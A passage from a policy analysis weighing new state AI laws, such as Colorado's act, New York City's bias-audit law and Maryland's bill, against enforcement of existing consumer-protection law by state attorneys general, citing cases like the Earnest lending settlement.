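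In July, EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked Weiser to strengthen the law through regulations. Their *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) calls for risk assessments before deployment, but an attorney general probably could not restore by regulation a duty that the legislature had just repealed. The groups had a better case for asking Weiser to let companies cure violations only rarely. A company can correct its notices within 60 days, but it usually can't give an applicant a job that someone else now holds.

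In August, the attorney general's office published proposed rules in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The office asked whether developers should have to disclose any testing they had done, or state that they had done none. Such a rule would not require testing, but it could encourage it, because few vendors would want to tell a customer in writing that they had not tested.

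The office also offered two ways to decide whether a system "materially influences" a decision, which determines whether the law applies. Under the stricter version, a system would be exempt only if its influence was trivial. The looser version could also exempt a system if other evidence played a significantly larger role. If a recruiter glanced at a software score but relied mostly on an interview, the stricter version would probably cover the software, but the looser one might not.

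The office chose the looser version in its October 6 draft, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The draft kept a presumption that a system mattered if the decision-maker reviewed its output and reached a result consistent with it. Crenshaw objected that a reviewer might reach the same conclusion independently. That can happen, but a company can rebut the presumption, and it can show how it made the decision much more easily than the applicant can.

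After a hearing on October 26, EPIC called the draft a positive step but said deployers could still use some provisions to evade responsibility. Weiser's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw wanted a binding grace period instead, and complained that the final rules would come out only shortly before the law took effect.

The lawsuit could delay enforcement further. In late April, a federal magistrate judge approved a joint request to pause enforcement (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). The order, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. Weiser can't investigate companies or take enforcement action against them over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction.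 In early October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described the case as continuing and enforcement as suspended.

If the order is still in force on January 1, companies will have new duties that nobody can enforce, because the order restrains the attorney general and only the attorney general can bring cases under the new law. A private right of action might have avoided this gap, since the order doesn't restrain anyone else. People could still sue under older laws, including Colorado's anti-discrimination act.

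### Narrower bills and chatbots

Unlike the broad bills in Maryland and Colorado, Public Citizen's *Model Artificial Intelligence Legislation for State Lawmakers* offers separate bills on particular harms, including sexual deepfakes, election deepfakes, chatbot toys and smart glasses that identify strangers. Only the health insurance bill deals directly with consequential decisions, and it would have medical professionals review coverage decisions made with AI. A legislature that adopts one of these bills doesn't have to define "high-risk" AI for the whole economy, but it leaves hiring, housing and lending to existing law.

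Several of the groups have recently turned to chatbots, where secrecy is less of a problem because users can usually see what the product does to them. EPIC testified for a Maryland chatbot bill in March 2026 and supported bills in South Carolina and Illinois that spring. It also wrote a model bill with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. Legislators introduced the model bill in seven states and, in a modified form, in Congress. By mid-July, it had cleared one state committee and no state had enacted it, according to the three groups.

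Colorado passed its own Chatbot Safety Act, which also takes effect in January. The three groups called its twelve exemptions "a compliance team's dream." They worried that the research exemption might cover ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched as a "research preview." They also saw no reason to exempt chatbots at theme parks, where many of the users would be children.

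## The case for relying on existing law, and the evidence on each disagreement

Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, wants states to stop writing bills like these and help their attorneys general instead. Frazier made this argument in March 2025, when hundreds of AI bills were pending in state legislatures. UDAP statutes already apply to every technology, so an attorney general can act on a new product as soon as it hurts someone. A new law may take a year or more to take effect, and Colorado's first AI act never did. Attorneys general can also adjust from one case to the next, while a statute written for today's products may be a poor fit for next year's. Frazier adds that separate rules for each profession could discourage developers from building useful tools for some of them.

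Frazier concedes that many attorney general offices "lack the technical capacity to stay abreast of the latest AI advances," and that their complaint systems are hard to use. Frazier proposes funding for technical staff, training from outside experts, and a simple complaint hotline like India's.

This concession helps the advocates less than it might seem to, because the same office usually has to enforce a new AI law too. If Maryland can afford the 11 extra people its attorney general thought House Bill 1331 might require, Frazier would presumably have them enforce the state's existing consumer-protection law.

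The argument is weaker for hidden decisions, such as when software rejects people without their knowledge. Frazier says little about these cases and mostly gives examples of cloned-voice scams, exaggerated accuracy claims and companies that collect too much data. Frazier also describes Colorado's first act as an attempt to regulate frontier models, but it covered systems that make consequential decisions.

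### What new rules might cost

Governor Glenn Youngkin made a similar case when he vetoed Virginia's bill on high-risk AI. He wrote in *Governor's Veto* (Virginia Governor's Office, 2025) that existing laws already cover discrimination, privacy, data use and libel, and that the bill's "rigid framework" would be hardest on small firms without legal departments.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had asked for the veto a month earlier. It wanted legislators to check whether existing law, such as the Virginia Human Rights Act, already covered the harms, and to write new rules only for the gaps. This order is sensible, and Washington State tried something similar through a task force run by its Attorney General's Office, which commissioned an analysis of the state and federal laws that apply to AI. The task force still made 11 policy recommendations, though that number doesn't show how many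 fill gaps in consumer-protection law.

The Chamber also cited its own finding that 98 percent of small businesses use tools that involve AI in some way. Most of those tools presumably don't decide who gets a job or a loan, so the figure is weak evidence of how many businesses the bill would have affected. ALEC Action (2025), the advocacy arm of a group that writes model bills for conservative state legislators, thought the bill would reach much further than its sponsors intended. It argued that terms such as "consequential decision" and "substantial factor" were broad enough to cover nearly all modern software that uses machine learning.

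EPIC made the opposite complaint about the same bill, that it thought companies could easily escape it. Both complaints could be right about a vague definition, because a cautious small firm may pay a lawyer and comply just in case, while a bolder company decides that the law doesn't apply to it. Neither Youngkin nor the two groups estimated what compliance would cost a typical company, so their objection is hard to weigh against the benefits.

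The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, worries more about private lawsuits than about compliance costs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, Goldberg and Hansen cite the federal law on unwanted calls and texts, which lets people recover up to $1,500 per message without showing any damage. People filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67 percent more than the year before. Under a federal disability law, one self-described "tester" sued more than 600 hotels over their websites without planning to stay at any of them. Goldberg and Hansen prefer to leave penalties to attorneys general, who can give a careful developer a chance to fix a mistake.

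These examples are a good reason to be cautious about the statutory damages that Williams proposed on behalf of EPIC. They are less relevant to someone who lost an apartment because of faulty software, since that person has a real injury. Goldberg and Hansen reply that such people can already sue under discrimination law, though that helps only if they know about the software.

### When existing law is itself the burden

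TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, is also uneasy about the UDAP statutes that Frazier praises. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Sayyed and Jung (2025) told the Justice Department that 20 states don't instruct their courts to follow federal case law on unfairness and deception. Courts in only five of the 20 have treated that case law as persuasive. A company that offers one chatbot nationwide could therefore violate one state's ban on unfair practices through conduct that is legal in another.

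They want Congress to stop states from applying their own consumer-protection laws to AI and to let attorneys general enforce the federal standard in federal court. An attorney general would normally have to give the FTC 30 days' notice, and the FTC could take over the case.

The worry about broad powers has some merit. In 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents about why chatbots had ranked President Trump unfavorably on antisemitism (covered in Kelley Drye's *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use*). It isn't obvious what a company would have to change to satisfy a demand like that.

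But TechFreedom would also rule out civil penalties when a state alleges that a novel AI practice is unfair or deceptive. A company might then face only an injunction and perhaps refunds, so it would have even less reason to run a bias test than in the earlier hypothetical. Szóka and colleagues also acknowledge that attorneys general "simply do not have the resources" to police every business in their states. They see this as a reason to allow private suits over small local disputes, but not over nationwide AI services.

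### Can attorneys general find hidden harms?

Massachusetts has produced the best evidence that they can. On July 10, 2025, Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender that used algorithmic models to decide who got loans and at what interest rate. The main allegations are in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*:

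- Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the "cohort default rate," the average rate at which borrowers from a given college default. Applicants could lose points because of how other people from their college had repaid their loans, and Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to lose them than white applicants.
- An automatic rule rejected anyone without at least a green card before considering whether the person could repay.
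- When employees turned down a loan, they had to pick the reason from a drop-down menu that left out some of the real ones. If the true reason was missing, they picked another, so some applicants received false explanations.
- Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, meaning worse results for some groups.

Campbell relied on the state's UDAP statute, Chapter 93A, and on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The office treated Earnest's failure to test as part of an unfair or deceptive practice, reasoning that Earnest had advertised its underwriting technology and that consumers would reasonably expect a lender to have safeguards against discrimination. If courts accepted that theory, Massachusetts lenders would come close to having a duty to test in advance, under a statute that doesn't mention AI. No court has ruled on the theory, and Earnest denied all the allegations.

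*No AI Law?* (Metrey, 2025), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the attorney general's office objected to the lack of testing, not to the default-rate data itself. But the settlement alleges that Earnest broke the law each time it used the default-rate variable, and it bars Earnest from using that variable or a college's rank in any future model.

Earnest must now test its models for bias every year, keep an inventory of them, use methods that let it give accurate reasons for a refusal, and report to the attorney general for several years. These requirements resemble much of what the advocates want legislatures to require, but they apply to only one company and don't include an independent auditor.

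The settlement also came late. Earnest had stopped using the default rate in the refinancing model in September 2017, nearly eight years earlier, and had dropped the green-card rule in June 2023. Anyone overcharged because of the model in 2016 had probably been paying the higher rate for years. The money went to the state, and Campbell could choose whether to pass any of it on to consumers.

Neither the settlement nor the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) explains what prompted the investigation. The answer would bear directly on the dispute. If investigators chose Earnest through their own monitoring of lenders, they may be able to find other hidden systems the same way. If a former employee or an advocacy group tipped them off, the case is closer to the lucky discoveries that Scherer described.

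Lenders also have to explain refusals, which makes lending unusually easy to investigate. Federal support for these cases may be shrinking, too. In *This Was Always the Plan but Regulators Shouldn't Accept It*, the advocacy group Protect Borrowers criticizes the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new interpretation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the group thinks will make enforcement harder. Campbell had also alleged that using the default-rate variable was an unfair practice under state law, so a similar case might survive.

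Several larger cases since then have involved products or harms that were easier to see. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI under their UDAP statutes. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the attorneys general accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. The suits show that attorneys general will sue one of the richest AI companies over its advertising, but they leave open whether anyone can find a biased hiring tool that its maker never advertised to the public.

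On the same day, 40 attorneys general asked for protections for children and consumers in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. States had begun investigating the company after a family's 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They found possible consumer-protection and privacy violations, but two years after the lawsuit they were trying to keep a buyer from undoing safety measures the company had adopted voluntarily. A private suit prompted the states' investigation, which is a point in favor of the private lawsuits that Goldberg and Hansen distrust.

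Rent-setting software is a closer match to the advocates' concerns, since tenants can't see how it works. Nine attorneys general reached a $7 million settlement with Greystar, the country's largest landlord (Kelley Drye, 2025). But the wider litigation is about whether landlords used RealPage's software to share private data and raise rents together. That is mainly an antitrust theory, so the settlement is weak evidence of how far UDAP law reaches.

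Counting cases doesn't help much yet. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) tracked 307 enforcement activities by attorneys general through April 2026, but that total combines AI with privacy and data security. A more useful count would cover only consequential decisions and record how each investigation began.

### Do attorneys general think existing law is enough?

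Attorneys general have twice written to Congress in large bipartisan groups to oppose federal preemption. In May 2025, 40 of them warned that the proposed ten-year moratorium would be "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" to prevent known harms from AI. But the moratorium seemed to leave UDAP statutes in place, according to Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*. The signers evidently thought states would lose something valuable even if attorneys general could still bring UDAP cases.

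The second letter, dated November 25, 2025, came from 36 attorneys general. *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, lists some of the state laws they wanted to protect, including rules on deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and disclosure of AI interactions. According to the association, most of the 20 states with broad privacy laws also let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions and require companies to assess the risks.

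The letters are mainly a defense of state power, though advocates could cite them as support for advance duties. New York Attorney General Letitia James, who helped lead the second effort, said that "every state should be able to enact and enforce its own AI regulations," as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*. An attorney general could agree with her and still think the state's UDAP statute is enough.

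Individual offices' requests to their own legislatures are better evidence. Maryland's Consumer Protection Division backed House Bill 1331, citing gaps in existing law. James proposed New York's FAIR Business Practices Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, 2025. Only the attorney general can enforce its new bans on unfair and abusive practices, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New York Expands Consumer Protection Law Giving the AG Broader Powers* (2026). James therefore found the old UDAP statute inadequate, but this fix was a broader UDAP statute, not a law about AI.

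Goldberg and Hansen cite the advisories from Massachusetts and Oregon as evidence that existing law gives people enough ways to seek a remedy. In those advisories, the states' attorneys general told companies that existing law applies to AI, which is different from saying it is sufficient. Both later signed the November letter.

### New York City's experiment with bias audits

New York City has tested advance duties the longest, having begun enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses software to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, not an attorney general.

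The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. Suppose a tool advances 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women. The "impact ratio" for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. The employer has to publish that figure, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. The others did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a human conclusion. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several can therefore post nothing and still comply. Outsiders couldn't tell employers with no duty to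 post from those breaking the law.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective." According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency had reviewed the audits that 32 companies posted and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the state's auditors called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, operators misdirected 75 percent of the calls.

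That percentage may rest on only 12 calls. The count of 12 comes from a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, which also reports two real complaints in two years.

Accounts of the law differ on whether the agency could investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller criticized the agency for not being more proactive, which suggests the auditors thought it could have done more. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools in some cases.

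People who prefer existing law can read this as a warning. The city created a new set of duties, most employers in the study posted nothing, and the enforcer lacked the expertise to check those that did. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favors free markets, cites the audit as one of several developments that make compliance more complex for employers. The city's experience gives some support to Frazier's advice to pay for expertise first.

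Advocates can reply that the city adopted a weak version of what they want. The law let employers decide whether it applied to them and relied on complaints about tools that applicants rarely see, both faults that EPIC and CDT criticized in other bills. The disclosures were also useful to skilled readers. The Comptroller's staff found their 17 potential problems in documents that a UDAP statute alone would not have required employers to publish.

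Neither reading shows whether the audits made hiring fairer. To find out, researchers could compare the same vendor's tool at employers inside and outside the city, before and after the law took effect. If impact ratios improved only where employers had to publish them, that would be strong evidence for advance duties. A regulator could also ask a random sample of employers to list their hiring software, which would show how many of those that published no audit were breaking the law. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how algorithmic tools affect employees, but a study of employees could easily miss the people the tools screened out.

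Frazier's alternative also needs testing. A state could give its attorney general several technologists and no new AI law, then count the biased hiring or tenant-screening systems the office found without a tip from a journalist or whistleblower. If it found a fair number, the advocates' argument about secrecy would be much weaker.
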